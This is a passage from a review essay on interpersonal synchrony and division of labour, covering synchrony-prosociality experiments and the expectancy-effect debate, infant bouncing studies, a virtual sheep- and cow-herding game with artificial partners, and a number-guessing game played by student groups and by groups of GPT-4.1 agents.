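The second row follows from the rules, since each member of a group that gives nothing earns $5.00 per round, and every token that all three give adds 25 cents to each member's earnings. The silent group gave little more than the group that sang out of time, so singing in time seems to have raised giving, rather than singing out of time having lowered it. Happiness did not rise, so good mood is an unlikely cause. Feeling like a team accounted for part of the extra giving from the third round on. The comparison is weakened because the silent group also did less together than the singers, and nobody in any group had a part that complemented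 the others'.

Liking follows a similar pattern. *A Narrative Review Examining the Utility of Interpersonal Synchrony* describes two experiments, with 44 and 74 students, in which participants tapped in or out of time with an experimenter. The better they kept time with the experimenter, the more they liked the experimenter, even after allowing for initial liking. Outside the laboratory, an existing bond can also increase synchrony. *Interactional synchrony*, a review, describes 5- to 9-year-olds whose brain activity aligned with their mother's during a shared task but not with that of a woman they did not know.

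### Whether expectations produce the effect

Meta-analyses by Rennung and Göritz (2016) and Mogan, Fischer and Bulbulia (2017), which pool the results of many experiments, found weak to moderate effects of synchrony on prosocial attitudes and behaviour. But experimenters who know which condition a participant is in can unintentionally influence the result, for example by being warmer to people who have just sung in time. Rennung and Göritz estimated that this was possible in about three-quarters of the published studies.

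Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, suspect that the prosocial effects of synchrony come from experimenters' and participants' expectations about it. They offer three kinds of evidence. When Rennung and Göritz counted only experiments whose experimenters did not know which condition participants were in, the effect on prosocial behaviour was no longer distinguishable from zero. Schachner and Garvin twice repeated the synchrony task from the public-goods experiment, also with experimenters who did not know the condition, and found no increase in cooperation, trust or team feeling. Atwood's team asked 216 people to read about the campus walk and predict how the walkers would feel. The readers expected people who walked in step to feel more connected, more trusting and more like a team, but no happier,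 which matched what the real walkers had reported.

The survey is weaker evidence than the replications. It shows that people have expectations that could produce the effect as a placebo, but not that those expectations did produce it. People might expect synchrony to bring others closer because they have seen it do so. Atwood and colleagues think such accurate insight is unlikely, and add that even a correct expectation would inflate the measured effect. The survey covered only feelings, so it does not show whether people expect walkers in step to give away more money.

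In reply, Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023), in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, point out that Rennung and Göritz still found an effect on attitudes when experimenters did not know the condition. They also cite a double-blind virtual reality experiment in which people felt closer to avatars that moved in time with them than to avatars that made the same movements out of time. But participants could see whether their avatar moved in time with them, so their own expectations could have affected the result. That is hard to avoid in any design, because people notice whether they are in time with someone.

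The reply does not dispute the result for behaviour. According to *Beyond unison* (Romero-Naranjo, 2026), that result rests on nine experiments, which could easily miss a modest effect. The evidence that moving in time makes people feel closer is currently stronger than the evidence that it makes them give something up. Rennung and Göritz also found larger effects on behaviour when people synchronised on purpose. This fits the expectancy objection, since people who are trying to keep time know they are synchronising. The finding fits equally well with the view that people learn something about a partner who is making an effort to coordinate.

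### Infants bounced in time and in alternation

Infants are useful here because they don't know what an experimenter hopes to find. Cirelli, Einarson and Trainor (2014), in *Interpersonal synchrony increases prosocial behavior in infants*, tested 48 infants aged 14 months. An assistant carried the infant in a sling, facing outwards, and bounced by bending her knees for 145 seconds while "Twist and Shout" played. The experimenter faced them and bounced too. For half of the infants, the two adults bounced in time with each other. For the other half, the headphones guiding the adults played different beats, so they bounced out of time. Within each half, the beats were evenly spaced for some infants and irregular for others.

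The experimenter then sat the infant on a mat and, nine times, dropped or failed to reach something she needed, such as a marker or a clothes peg. Each time, the infant had 30 seconds to hand it to her. For the first ten seconds, the experimenter looked only at the object. She then looked back and forth between the object and the infant, and finally named the object aloud.

Infants who had bounced in time with the experimenter handed back 50.6 per cent of the objects, against 34.0 per cent for the others, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The effect was clearer in the first ten seconds, before she had appealed to the infant, when the figures were 25.8 and 13.1 per cent. Bouncing in time made no difference to helping after the first ten seconds. Cirelli and colleagues think this later helping may reflect compliance more than a wish to help. Helping did not depend on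 whether the beat was regular.

These infants moved in the same way and at the same time as the experimenter. To find out which of the two mattered, Cirelli's team ran an antiphase condition with 20 more infants. It used the regular beat and the same procedure, except that the experimenter reached the top of her bounce, legs straight, on the sound that marked the bottom of the assistant's bounce. Alternating should have led to less helping than bouncing together if infants respond to a mirror image of their own movement, and to as much helping if they respond to a steady relation between the two movements.

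Infants who had bounced in antiphase handed back 47.8 per cent of the objects, reliably more than those who had bounced out of time and not reliably fewer than those who had bounced in time. Help in the first ten seconds followed the same pattern. The comparison is limited because the antiphase infants were in a separate experiment from the other groups, and half the infants in those groups had heard irregular beats. With 20 infants, the researchers could also have missed a moderate difference between alternating and bouncing together.

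The result only partly answers the question of imitative and complementary action. It shows that partners need not do the same thing at the same moment, but both still bounced, and their bounces did not combine to produce any outcome. The infant's part was neither planned nor emergent coordination, because the assistant did the moving. The effect came from being moved in a steady relation to someone.

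The expectancy objection applies to some extent even here, because the experimenter who needed help was the one who had bounced, and she could see whether the infant had moved in time with her. Cirelli and colleagues checked for this by showing videos of her to adults who did not know the conditions. Sixteen watched the bouncing and another sixteen watched her with the infants afterwards, and neither group could reliably tell the conditions apart. Tunçgenç and colleagues add that a later study of infants used different experimenters for the bouncing and the helping and still found an effect.

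The same laboratory found that bouncing in time did not change how much infants helped a neutral stranger (Cirelli, Wan and Trainor, 2014). In its later study, according to Romero-Naranjo, infants gave a second adult extra help only if they had seen that she was an affiliate of the first. By contrast, the adults van Baaren studied were also more generous to people who had not copied them. Cirelli, Wan and colleagues (2017) found that bouncing in time increased helping even without music, though infants fussed far more and took longer to help.

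A recent attempt to replicate the finding failed. Todoriki, Yu and Myowa (2026), in *Revisiting the Prosocial Effect of Interpersonal Synchrony in Infants*, tested 36 Japanese infants of about 15 months before and after bouncing. Helping did not change reliably in either the 18 who bounced in time or the 18 who did not. But many of the infants never helped. Before the bouncing they helped on 21 per cent of occasions, compared with 56 per cent for infants from the same database in a different task before the pandemic. The data were collected between August and December 2020, and Todoriki and colleagues suspect that infants who had met few strangers were wary of the one in the study. If so, their wariness may have hidden an effect of synchrony, and the result is only weak evidence against the original finding.

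### Adults who alternate

Results for adults who alternate are mixed. In *How Moving Together Brings Us Together*, Cross, Wilson and Golonka (2016) had 66 students work in pairs, each moving a dot with a joystick, either in phase or in antiphase with their partner. In a control condition, partners moved their dots at different speeds and in different shapes. Everyone then played a public-goods game in which each token given away earned both partners three points, and each token kept earned its owner five. The player with the most points won £40 in vouchers, so giving away a token helped a competitor.

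Pairs who had moved in-phase gave more than the control pairs. Antiphase pairs fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either. Cross and colleagues suspected that people who were working hard to alternate two dots had paid little attention to each other, so they ran the two coordinated conditions again with 44 new students and put a mirror in front of each pair. Antiphase pairs who could see each other gave more than antiphase pairs who had watched only the dots, and about as much as in-phase pairs. This second experiment had no control group, so the conclusion that alternating raises giving above the ordinary level depends on comparing separate experiments.

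In the same data, the pairs who coordinated best did not give the most. Giving changed reliably, but trust and feelings of closeness did not in any condition. Wiltermuth and Heath's participants, by contrast, gave more partly because they felt like a team. One possible reason for the difference is that Cross and colleagues asked about closeness before and after the task, and some people may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

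*Synchronous and anti-phase drumming elicit similar prosocial behavior ratings* (McWeeny, Luoma and colleagues, 2024) used a more natural task. Fifty pairs drummed to a beat and kept going for a minute after it stopped. They did this four times. In 21 pairs, both people drummed on every beat. In 19, they alternated, with one person taking the bass-drum beats and the other the snare. The remaining ten pairs drummed alone in separate rooms. Each person hit their drum once a second in every condition, so no group worked harder than another.

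Both groups who drummed together rated their partner higher than the solitary drummers did on trust, similarity, cooperation and team feeling. Drumming on the same beat and alternating produced similar ratings, and for every question the data were more than three times as probable if these two groups did not differ as if they did. The higher ratings could come from company alone, because the solitary drummers lacked both company and coordination, and no group drummed in the same room at different speeds. The experiment also cannot show whether the ratings would have led to help, because about 87 per cent of participants already cooperated in a trust game before drumming, which left little room for an increase.

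### Playing different parts

Alternating drummers are closer to complementary action than bouncing infants are, because together they make a pattern that neither plays alone. But they still do the same thing, at different times. The evidence on whether partners who do different things help each other afterwards is thin, and much of it comes from children.

*Long-term music instruction is partially associated with the development of socioemotional skills* describes a 2010 study by Kirschner and Tomasello in which 4-year-olds were more likely to help and cooperate with another child after a musical game. In that game the children sang and walked in time to music, while in the comparison game they walked and made sounds without music or a common beat. The extra help could therefore come from the music, the common beat or the fun of the game. When Kirschner and Ilari later compared children who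 drummed together with children who drummed alone, they found no effect.

Wan and Fu put 124 five-year-olds in pairs and gave the two children in each pair different parts. One played a drum and the other a bell, taking turns, as pictures of the instruments fell down a screen at either a steady or a randomly changing pace. In some pairs the bell repeated the drum's rhythm, in others it always played the opposite (two strokes when the drum played one, and one when it played two), and in others the two rhythms were unrelated. The children then had to fasten aprons that buttoned at the back, which was quicker if they did each other's. In a separate task, one child's box of beads spilled while both were racing to finish, so the other child lost time by stopping to help.

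After a steady beat, 69 per cent cooperated over the aprons and 55 per cent helped with the beads, compared with 42 and 24 per cent after an irregular beat. Whether the rhythms matched made no difference. Pairs who buttoned each other's aprons were no more likely than other pairs to help with the beads.

This result suggests that knowing when a partner will act matters more than acting alike. It conflicts with the infant experiment, where an irregular beat worked as well as a regular one. Wan and Fu suggest that the beat matters more to children who make the music than to infants who are bounced to it. But all the five-year-olds took turns, so the experiment did not test whether turn-taking produces more or less helping than playing in unison.

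McWeeny and colleagues find a related problem in one of the meta-analyses. Mogan and colleagues concluded that synchrony has larger effects than movements that are merely "coordinated", but some people in the coordinated category each followed their own metronome at a different speed. Because they were keeping time with a machine rather than each other, we can learn little from this comparison about partners whose different movements fit together.

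Complementary parts may also do more for cooperation than unison. Romero-Naranjo argues that unison hides individual effort. If one singer in a crowd stops, the tune goes on, but if players split a melody so that each fills the other's gaps, everyone can tell who missed a note. Older research on groups supports the claim about unison. People clap and shout less hard as a group gets bigger, and most of the drop disappears when they believe that others can identify their contribution. On Romero-Naranjo's account, musicians learn who is reliable and should later cooperate more with those people. If synchrony instead works by blurring the line between self and other, they should feel equally warm towards everyone in the group.

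Learning who is reliable takes time. Suppose two partners hold their parts about 80 per cent of the time when something goes wrong, but one is 20 percentage points more reliable. Romero-Naranjo estimates that a listener needs about 31 such incidents per partner to tell them apart (2 × 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.2²). In a group of four, with six incidents a minute shared among three partners, that takes about 15 minutes. Most of the tasks above lasted only a few minutes, so they could be too short to show such an effect even if it exists.

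Romero-Naranjo lists a comparison of interlocking parts with unison among the experiments still to run. It would need patterns of equal difficulty, experimenters who do not know the condition, and a group who act side by side without coordinating. It would also need a test afterwards of whether practising different parts makes people better at dividing up a new task. The number-choosing game and the game of trust do not measure this, because both pay partners for making the same choice. The experiment would also bear on the expectancy objection. Many people believe that marching or singing in unison bonds a group, and if fewer believe this of interlocking parts, an equal effect from both would be hard to explain by belief.

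## Herding with a human or artificial partner

The team that designed the collision task also built a game in which two people have several jobs to do and nobody tells them who does which. *Investigating Strategy Discovery and Coordination in a Novel Virtual Sheep Herding Game* (Nalepka, Riehm and colleagues, 2015) describes the first version. Two players, who may not talk, stand on opposite sides of a tabletop screen showing a fenced field. Each moves a virtual sheepdog by sliding a hand-held sensor across the table. Virtual sheep wander at random and run directly away from any dog that comes within 10 cm. A pair wins a one-minute trial by keeping all the sheep inside a circle 19 cm across for at least 70 per cent of the last 45 seconds. The session ends after eight wins or 45 minutes.

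### From chasing strays to swinging in rhythm

In *Herd Those Sheep* (2017), Nalepka's team reports that every pair began with each player mostly herding the sheep on their own side of the field, which the team calls "search and recover". Nalepka, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Task dynamics define the contextual emergence of human corralling behaviors*, add that each player went after the sheep on their side that had strayed farthest from the middle. This is complementary action, because the players chase different sheep and the herd stays together only if both succeed. Nobody assigned the halves, and Patil, Nalepka and colleagues (2020), in *Hopf Bifurcations in Complex Multiagent Activity*, think the split came from where the players stood.

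Search and recover is good enough for three sheep but often fails with seven, because others escape while a player is fetching one back. Some pairs found a better method. They first chased strays to bring the herd together, then each player swung their dog back and forth in a semicircle round their own side, so that the two dogs kept the herd between them. This method depended more on rhythm than on sharing out the strays. The players' swings tended to fall in-phase or in antiphase, as pendulum swings do. In the 2015 experiment, 31 of 44 pairs reached eight wins, and 29 of those used this method. In the other two, one player raced round the herd while the other stood mostly idle.

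Far fewer pairs took up swinging in a later experiment. In *Incidental Coupling of Perceptual-Motor Behaviors Associated with Solution Insight*, Nalepka, O'Connor and colleagues (2023) had 30 pairs herd seven sheep in virtual reality. Twenty-four pairs reached eight wins, but both players took up swinging in only nine. The two studies are hard to compare because the later one counted players as swinging only if they completed more than one swing every two seconds. When both players swung, the herd stayed inside the circle about 13 seconds longer per one-minute trial than when both chased strays. Swinging came later in a session than chasing, so practice may explain part of this gap. But before they discovered swinging, the pairs who did so had performed no better than the others.

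The players did not both need to swing. In some pairs one player swung while the other kept chasing, and these trials were 11.5 seconds better than trials with chasing alone, a gain not reliably different from the gain when both swung. According to the review *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, 2025), swinging in-phase and swinging in antiphase work equally well. The 2023 study found that the players' hand and eye movements were less strongly linked when both swung than when both chased. The researchers suggest that swinging takes more physical effort but less attention. So the rhythmic movement seems to keep the sheep in, and the coupling between the players is probably a by-product.

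Although the players' movements now match, they still divide the labour, each guarding a different half of the herd. In a version of the game where a new sheep can appear outside the herd, one player fetches it while the other circles the whole herd alone.

Players who discovered the rhythm often described a sudden insight, so they seem to have adopted it on purpose. But it may start as a side effect of chasing. In computer simulations for the 2021 study, agents that only chased strays fell into something like swinging when the researchers gave them the quick movements of a hand on a table. A human player may then notice the rhythm and repeat it deliberately, so that emergent coordination becomes partly planned within a single session. The 2023 study offers slight support for this. The hand and eye positions of pairs that later discovered the rhythm coincided about one percentage point more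 often than those of other pairs, though their movements were no more strongly linked.

Players might also have been tracing the circles drawn on the field. Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues (2017) tested this in *First Step is to Group Them* by removing the circles and telling 19 new pairs only to gather the sheep together. The sheep turned red when they were close enough to each other. Five pairs still settled on swinging. In their winning trials they kept the herd together for 44.1 of the last 45 seconds on average, against 39.9 seconds for pairs who relied on chasing. Changing how players moved had more effect. In the 2021 study, 39 pairs herded by walking round a large virtual space, and the successful ones learned to circle the herd in one direction instead of swinging back and forth.

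### A partner built from players' movements

Nalepka's team turned these observations into a model that could control a dog on its own. It works in four steps:

1. Of the sheep that are closer to it than to its partner, the dog picks the one farthest from the middle, or the one about to be.
2. A force like a spring's pulls the dog to a point just beyond that sheep, so that the sheep runs back towards the middle. Damping, which works like friction, stops the dog from overshooting.
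3. Once all the sheep on its side are close to the middle, the damping becomes negative. It now adds energy instead of removing it, and the dog starts to swing from side to side. Other terms limit the size of the swing.
4. A coupling term, like the one for rocking chairs and pendulums, draws the two dogs' swings towards in-phase or antiphase.

The first step divides the labour without communication between the partners. Two dogs with identical rules will go after different sheep because they are in different places, whereas identical players in the Go-and-Defer game have no such difference between them. Ten simulated pairs in the version without circles took 16.8 minutes on average to reach eight wins, close to the 16-minute minimum for eight two-minute trials. The human pairs who swung took 26 minutes.

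The team then tested the model with human partners in *Human social motor solutions for human-machine interaction in dynamical task contexts* (Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues, 2019). Novices played in virtual reality with another novice, with a person who was expert at the game, or with an artificial partner that ran the model. All the partners appeared as similar human figures. Pairs with the artificial partner performed as well as human pairs, and according to the 2025 review, novices did about as well with it as with the human expert. Pairs with the artificial partner also fell into the same in-phase and antiphase swinging. Afterwards, 63 per cent of those who played with the artificial partner believed that it was a person.

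One swinging partner can contain the sheep almost as well as two, so the novices may have done well without learning to herd. A later training study by Rigoli and colleagues, described in the review, gives better evidence of learning. People who had trained with the model then did new herding tasks with others who had received the same training, and they performed as well as people trained by a human expert, or better. The novices therefore learned something from the artificial partner that they could use with human partners, though it is unclear from this result whether they learned the rhythm, when to use it, or both.

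### Three ways to choose a cow

The tabletop partner has to hold a restless herd in place, so how it moves matters as much as which sheep it picks. In a newer version of the game, the choice of animal matters more. Players see the field from ground level and drive cows into a marked zone in the centre. A cow stands still until a herder comes within 10 metres, so the pair doesn't have to contain a drifting herd and mainly has to decide who takes which cow, and in what order. The single-player original comes from bin Kamruddin, Sandison and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling human navigation and decision dynamics in a first-person herding task*.

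In November 2026 the group compared three artificial partners for the two-player game. bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, gave all three the same movement model, which steers a herder by changing its heading, the direction in which it travels. Writing h for the heading, the model is:

d²h/dt² = −b · dh/dt + G + T + ΣO

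The left side is how quickly the herder's turning speeds up or slows down. The terms on the right are as follows.

- −b · dh/dt damps the turning, so that the herder doesn't swerve.
- G turns the herder towards a point behind the chosen cow, on the line from the centre of the zone through the cow. The pull is proportional to how far off course the herder is, so at the same distance an error of 30 degrees produces three times the pull of an error of 10. It also strengthens as the herder gets closer to the point.
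- T turns the herder away from the chosen cow itself, so that it does not startle the cow from the wrong side. This push fades once the herder is lined up behind the cow.
- ΣO adds up smaller pushes away from the zone, the other cows and the partner.

Suppose the chosen cow stands north-east of the zone and the herder is coming from the south-west. G pulls the herder to the far side of the cow, while T and ΣO bend the route round the cow and the zone. The herder then advances from the north-east, and the cow runs south-west into the zone.

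The model needs a target cow as input, and the three partners differ only in how they choose that cow. Each has a *policy*, a procedure that takes in the state of the game and returns a cow's number.

The first policy is a set of rules based on how people play. The herder picks the cow that requires the smallest change of angle, but skips any cow closer to the partner than to itself. If all the cows are closer to the partner, it picks the one farthest from the partner. If other cows lie within 20 degrees of the chosen one, as seen from the zone, it starts with the most distant and collects the others on the way in. The single-player version of these rules predicted the order in which people took three cows in about 79 per cent of trials.

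**Self-play.** The second policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to earn more reward. It trained with other networks of the same kind. With three cows in the field, it earned 0.2 for each cow brought in and lost 0.4 for each escape. It also lost 0.0001 at every time step, so a delay of 2,000 steps cancelled out the reward for one cow. The reward did not favour playing like a person. The researchers trained for 150 million steps and kept the two networks that finished fastest.

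The third policy, **human-sensitive**, used the same network design, rewards and amount of training, but each network trained with the rule-based agent as its partner. That agent's rules were derived from human behaviour, and no network trained with a person.

Because the policies share one movement model, a partner can't seem more human just because it turns more smoothly. If the self-play partner takes a route that people rarely use, the reason is the cows it picked or their order. The researchers acknowledge that sharing a movement model may hide differences in how people coordinate with each partner. The shared model also prevents an agent from learning to signal its choice through its movement, as leaders in the bottle task seem to have done.

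### How humanlike the partners were

Seventy-one students at Macquarie University in Sydney took part, and the researchers analysed the 62 with complete data. Of these, 22 played with the rule-based partner and 20 with each of the others, without knowing which policy their partner used. Each student played 24 trials with three, four or five cows. The first six were practice, which left 18 for analysis.

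The researchers compared every player, human and artificial, with people who had played the same trials in human pairs. One score measured how closely a player's sequence of cows matched those of 21 people who had started from the same position. The method stretches or compresses the sequences in time to compare them, so a slow player who takes the same cows in the same order still scores well. The other score measured how closely a player's path kept to parts of the field that people had often used. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows how much more humanlike one artificial partner was than another where the difference was reliable.

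| | Rule-based over human-sensitive | Rule-based over self-play | Human-sensitive over self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of cows, 3 in the field | 0.014 | 0.022 | No reliable gap |
| Choice of cows, 4 in the field | No reliable gap | 0.023 | No reliable gap |
| Choice of cows, 5 in the field | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| Path, all trials | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.049 |

The rule-based partner was the most humanlike and the self-play partner the least. The gaps in choice were widest with five cows, when there was most to decide, but most were small on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for each trained partner come from only two networks, so some of the difference between the trained partners could be due to those particular networks rather than the training method.

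The researchers expected the human players to show the same ranking, behaving most typically with the rule-based partner and least typically with the self-play one. Instead, people's paths were about equally typical with all three partners, and so were their choices of cow with three or four in the field. With five cows, people who played with the rule-based partner made more typical choices than those who played with the human-sensitive one, by 0.052 (p just under 0.05). People with the self-play partner did not differ reliably from either group.

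bin Kamruddin and colleagues suggest that people compensated for the self-play partner's unusual choices, and perhaps let the human-sensitive partner take the lead because it seemed capable. They call this speculative. Compensation is an awkward explanation, because people who were adjusting to an unusual partner would probably have made unusual choices themselves. It is simpler to conclude that the partner's policy made little difference to how people played, at least in groups of about 20.

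### Humanlike partners and good partners

A humanlike partner is not necessarily a good teammate. The study cannot show which of the three partners would make the best one, because it does not report how fast the teams finished or what people thought of their partners. The rule-based partner also had an advantage on the measures used. Its rules came from people who had played the same kind of game in the same laboratory, and the researchers predicted that it would do best for that reason.

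The human-sensitive partner is a network trained beside the rule-based agent, but it is not rewarded for copying that agent. If the agent goes for one cow, the network gets more reward by going for another. It therefore learns to complement a humanlike partner, and might do so very well by making choices that few people would make. The network would lose points for those choices if it were scored on resemblance to people. To find out whether it fits in with people, researchers would have to measure the team, for example by timing the trials and counting how often both herders go after the same cow.

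Still, designers have a reason to prefer a division of labour that people expect. If two cows stand equally far from both herders, either way of sharing them is equally fast, so the reward does not favour one. Two copies of a network can settle on one way during training and stick to it, because each can rely on the other to do its part. A person who joins the game cannot know which way they settled on. A rule such as "leave the cows nearer your partner to your partner" is easier to guess, and people already follow something like it. The present study shows that this kind of rule makes an agent choose as people do, but it does not show that people perform better with such an agent. Researchers tested self-play partners more directly in a cooking game, where they recorded team scores.

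The evidence is also narrow, since the players were students, about 19 years old on average, who played one game with at most five cows, and the human pairs used for comparison came from the same laboratory. Working out rules like these takes a long analysis of human play, whereas a network can learn a policy from simulation alone. This difference may matter more in games too complex for anyone to write down the rules. The group is now testing the rules with up to 12 cows and three herders. The present rule could fail with three herders, because if one of them is closest to every cow, the other two would both go after the cow farthest from that herder.

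## A number-guessing game for groups of people and of language models

Two herders can divide the work according to where each is standing. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) introduced a game without this clue. A computer picks a hidden target between 51 and 100. In each round, every member of a group names a whole number from 0 to 50, without talking to the others or seeing their numbers. The computer adds up the numbers and tells everyone whether the sum is too high, too low or correct. The game ends when the sum hits the target or after 15 rounds.

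Suppose that three people each name 30 and the target is 70. The sum is 90, which is too high. If all three drop by 10, the sum is 60, which is too low. If all three then rise by 10, the sum returns to 90, and the cycle could repeat forever. If instead one person drops by 10 twice while the other two stay at 30, the sum falls to 80 and then to 70.

Smaller steps would not fully solve the problem. Three people who always name the same number can only produce multiples of three, and 70 is not one of them. They have to do different things, and it is useful for some of them to leave their number unchanged, because a person who changes theirs can learn from the feedback only if the others have not changed theirs too.

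Acting alike can work if the players also know the size of the error. When the sum is "too high by 20" and there are four players, each can lower their number by five. Players got this information in half of the games in the 2011 study, but they rarely used it this way. In rounds where the error divided evenly among the players, about 15 per cent of people in groups of two or three made the equal correction, and nobody in groups of ten or more did.

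### How students took on different roles

The players in the 2011 study were 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. Each group played ten games, alternating between the two kinds of feedback.

| Average rounds per game | Direction and size of error | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players | 4.31 | 6.78 |
| 4–7 players | 8.72 | 9.78 |
| 10–17 players | 11.05 | 11.95 |

A lone player who was told only the direction of the error could halve the remaining range each time and finish in 4.64 rounds on average. A player who was also told the size of the error would need at most two. The students' extra rounds therefore came from not knowing what the others would do, and the number of extra rounds rose with group size. Groups of all sizes got faster with practice.

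To work out what rule people followed, Roberts and Goldstone simulated players with different rules in the direction-only games. Simulated players who chose a new random step each round took 13.63 rounds on average. Those who each had their own step size and tended to shrink it over the rounds took 12.00. Those who shrank it only when the feedback switched between "too high" and "too low" took 10.29, close to the students' 10.51. The students also cut their steps much more after a switch than when the feedback stayed the same.

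This rule requires no beliefs about the other players. Each simulated player drew its own step size at random in the second round, so some moved a lot and others hardly at all. Students in large groups similarly differed in how strongly they reacted to the feedback, and in groups of ten or more, games ended sooner when these differences were larger (standardised coefficient −0.395, p = 0.012). In groups of two or three, these differences did not predict how quickly games ended.

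The result for large groups comes from 40 games played by only four groups, so one unusual group could have strongly influenced it. Cause and effect could also be reversed. People take smaller steps as a game goes on, so everyone's average step may be small in a long game, which leaves less room for differences between players.

Interviews after the games support the idea that people took on roles. Many members of large groups said that they stopped reacting once the sum was close, because they expected someone else to react and did not want to overshoot. Holding back helped the group, since extra reactions would have slowed it down, but if everyone waits, the sum stays where it is. At least one person in each large group deliberately moved in the wrong direction to offset an expected overreaction, which made the groups take longer to finish.

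In *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2024) suggest that roles emerge when each member adjusts their behaviour to complement what they expect the others to do. They identify five features of this process: communication, adaptation to feedback, repulsion, planning at several levels and working out what others intend. The game allows no communication, and in the simulations, adaptation to feedback and some initial variety were enough to match the speed of human groups. The people who held back because they expected others to move were also using beliefs about their partners. In the terms used for the collision task, the instructions set the outcome, nobody assigned the parts, and some players seem to have planned their own part as the game went on.

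### Ten copies of one model

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of language-model agents play the game. All the agents were copies of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Each agent saw its own past guesses and the feedback on them ("too high" or "too low"), and replied with its next guess. It did not know how many others were playing.

In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent lowered the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 8 per cent. At that rate, a group of 15 has a little over a third of the odds of a group of three. Riedl also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 per cent, as one would expect if copies of a model need some way to differ.

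The main experiment used groups of ten at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts.

- The *plain* prompt gave the task and advised the agent to guess the midpoint of the range that was still possible.
- The *persona* prompt added a character description. One agent, for example, was a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music and mentors young refugees.
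- The *think-of-others* prompt included a persona and also asked the agent to consider what the others might guess, whether some were guessing high or low, and how to complement them.

The advice about midpoints makes the task harder for a group. If the target is 73 and ten agents all follow the advice exactly, they all name 25, then 12, 6, 9, 7 and 8, which gives sums of 250, 120, 60, 90, 70 and 80. Each agent has learned that 7 is too low and 8 is too high, and no whole number lies between them. Riedl simulated agents like these and found that they succeeded only when the target was divisible by the size of the group.

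### Redundancy and synergy

Riedl wanted to know whether the agents formed a team or were ten separate guessers. The test uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), a follow-up paper from October 2026, explains that two sources can contribute information in different ways. *Redundant* information is available from either source, like the time on two clocks that agree. *Unique* information is available from only one. *Synergistic* information is available only from both together. For example, many staircases have a light with a switch at each end. Seeing one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, because that also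 depends on the other, but someone who knows the wiring and sees both switches can tell.

The total information that two sources A and B give about an outcome Y is the sum of these parts:

I(A, B; Y) = Redundancy + Unique to A + Unique to B + Synergy

In one of Riedl's main tests, A and B are the current guesses of two agents, and Y is the pair of guesses they make in the next round. Suppose that A's guess alone gives 0.3 bits of information about Y, B's alone gives 0.2, and both together give 0.6. Riedl related these measures to success using a common convention that sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single amounts, here 0.2. That leaves 0.1 bits unique to A, none unique to B, and 0.3 bits of synergy.

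Riedl interprets redundancy as alignment on the shared goal and synergy as complementary contributions, but both measure how well guesses predict later guesses, not whether the agents' actions are alike. If one agent always raises its guess by as much as another lowers its own, their actions complement each other. Yet each guess then reveals the other, so all the information is redundant and there is no synergy. A high or low synergy score therefore does not establish whether the agents have divided the labour.

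### What the prompts changed

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl also tested whether some agents consistently named higher or lower numbers than others in their group, or changed their numbers at a different rate. More groups showed such differences with the persona prompt than with the plain one, and more still with the think-of-others prompt. Which personas a group had did not reliably affect its success, so having a label may matter more than what the label is. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), a single distinguishing label is also enough for identical agents that must choose different targets.

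Some of this is agents following instructions, since the think-of-others prompt asked them to consider roles and complement the group. The result still shows that prompts can produce lasting differences between copies of a model, but not that those differences were useful to the copies or would have developed without the agents being asked.

Riedl then tested how well the current guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error, the distance between the sum of its guesses and the target. With the plain and persona prompts, the prediction was no better than chance. With the think-of-others prompt it was clearly better, but three agents' guesses predicted the error hardly any better than those of the best two among them. Riedl concludes that these groups' stability came from alignment between pairs, and suggests that the agents aligned because they were all responding to the same group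 feedback. This is more like people setting off together when a traffic light changes than people dividing up a task.

The strongest evidence that a mixture of alignment and difference helps comes from comparing groups. Neither redundancy nor synergy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), and groups did better when both were high. Each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of synergy on the odds of success by about 1.27 (e^0.24).

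This result rests on very little data from each group. Successful groups stop early, so Riedl measured redundancy and synergy over only the first ten rounds to compare groups fairly. Ten rounds give nine steps from one round to the next. Even with each guess reduced to "high" or "low", two agents' current and next guesses can combine in 16 ways, so at least seven combinations never occur for any pair. Riedl corrected for the bias this causes and averaged over many groups, but the estimate for any one group is still rough. About 23 per cent of groups finished before the tenth round and had no measurement, so Riedl gave extra weight to similar groups to compensate. Riedl also did not control how much redundancy or synergy a group had, so something else could have raised both the measures and the chance of success.

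The effect of the think-of-others prompt on synergy is also unclear. In the basic test, 18 per cent of groups with that prompt showed significant synergy, against 37 per cent with the plain prompt and 44 per cent with personas alone. In a stricter test, which compared the groups with simulated midpoint-guessers and sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only the think-of-others prompt passed. A separate analysis estimated that this prompt raised success slightly by increasing early synergy, but the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.053). The follow-up paper, which contains no new games, nevertheless describes the prompt as shifting coordination "toward synergy dominance", a stronger claim than the 2025 results support.

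Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that theory does not determine what to count as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to define redundancy, and that some of the aims behind the competing definitions of redundancy are incompatible. They recommend choosing on theoretical grounds and checking whether other choices give the same answer. They also argue that identical or tightly coupled parts can provide only redundant information, so a system's parts must differ for it to have synergy. This fits the ten midpoint-guessers, but the pair that always moves in opposite directions shows that tightly coupled agents can still complement each other's actions.

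### Other models

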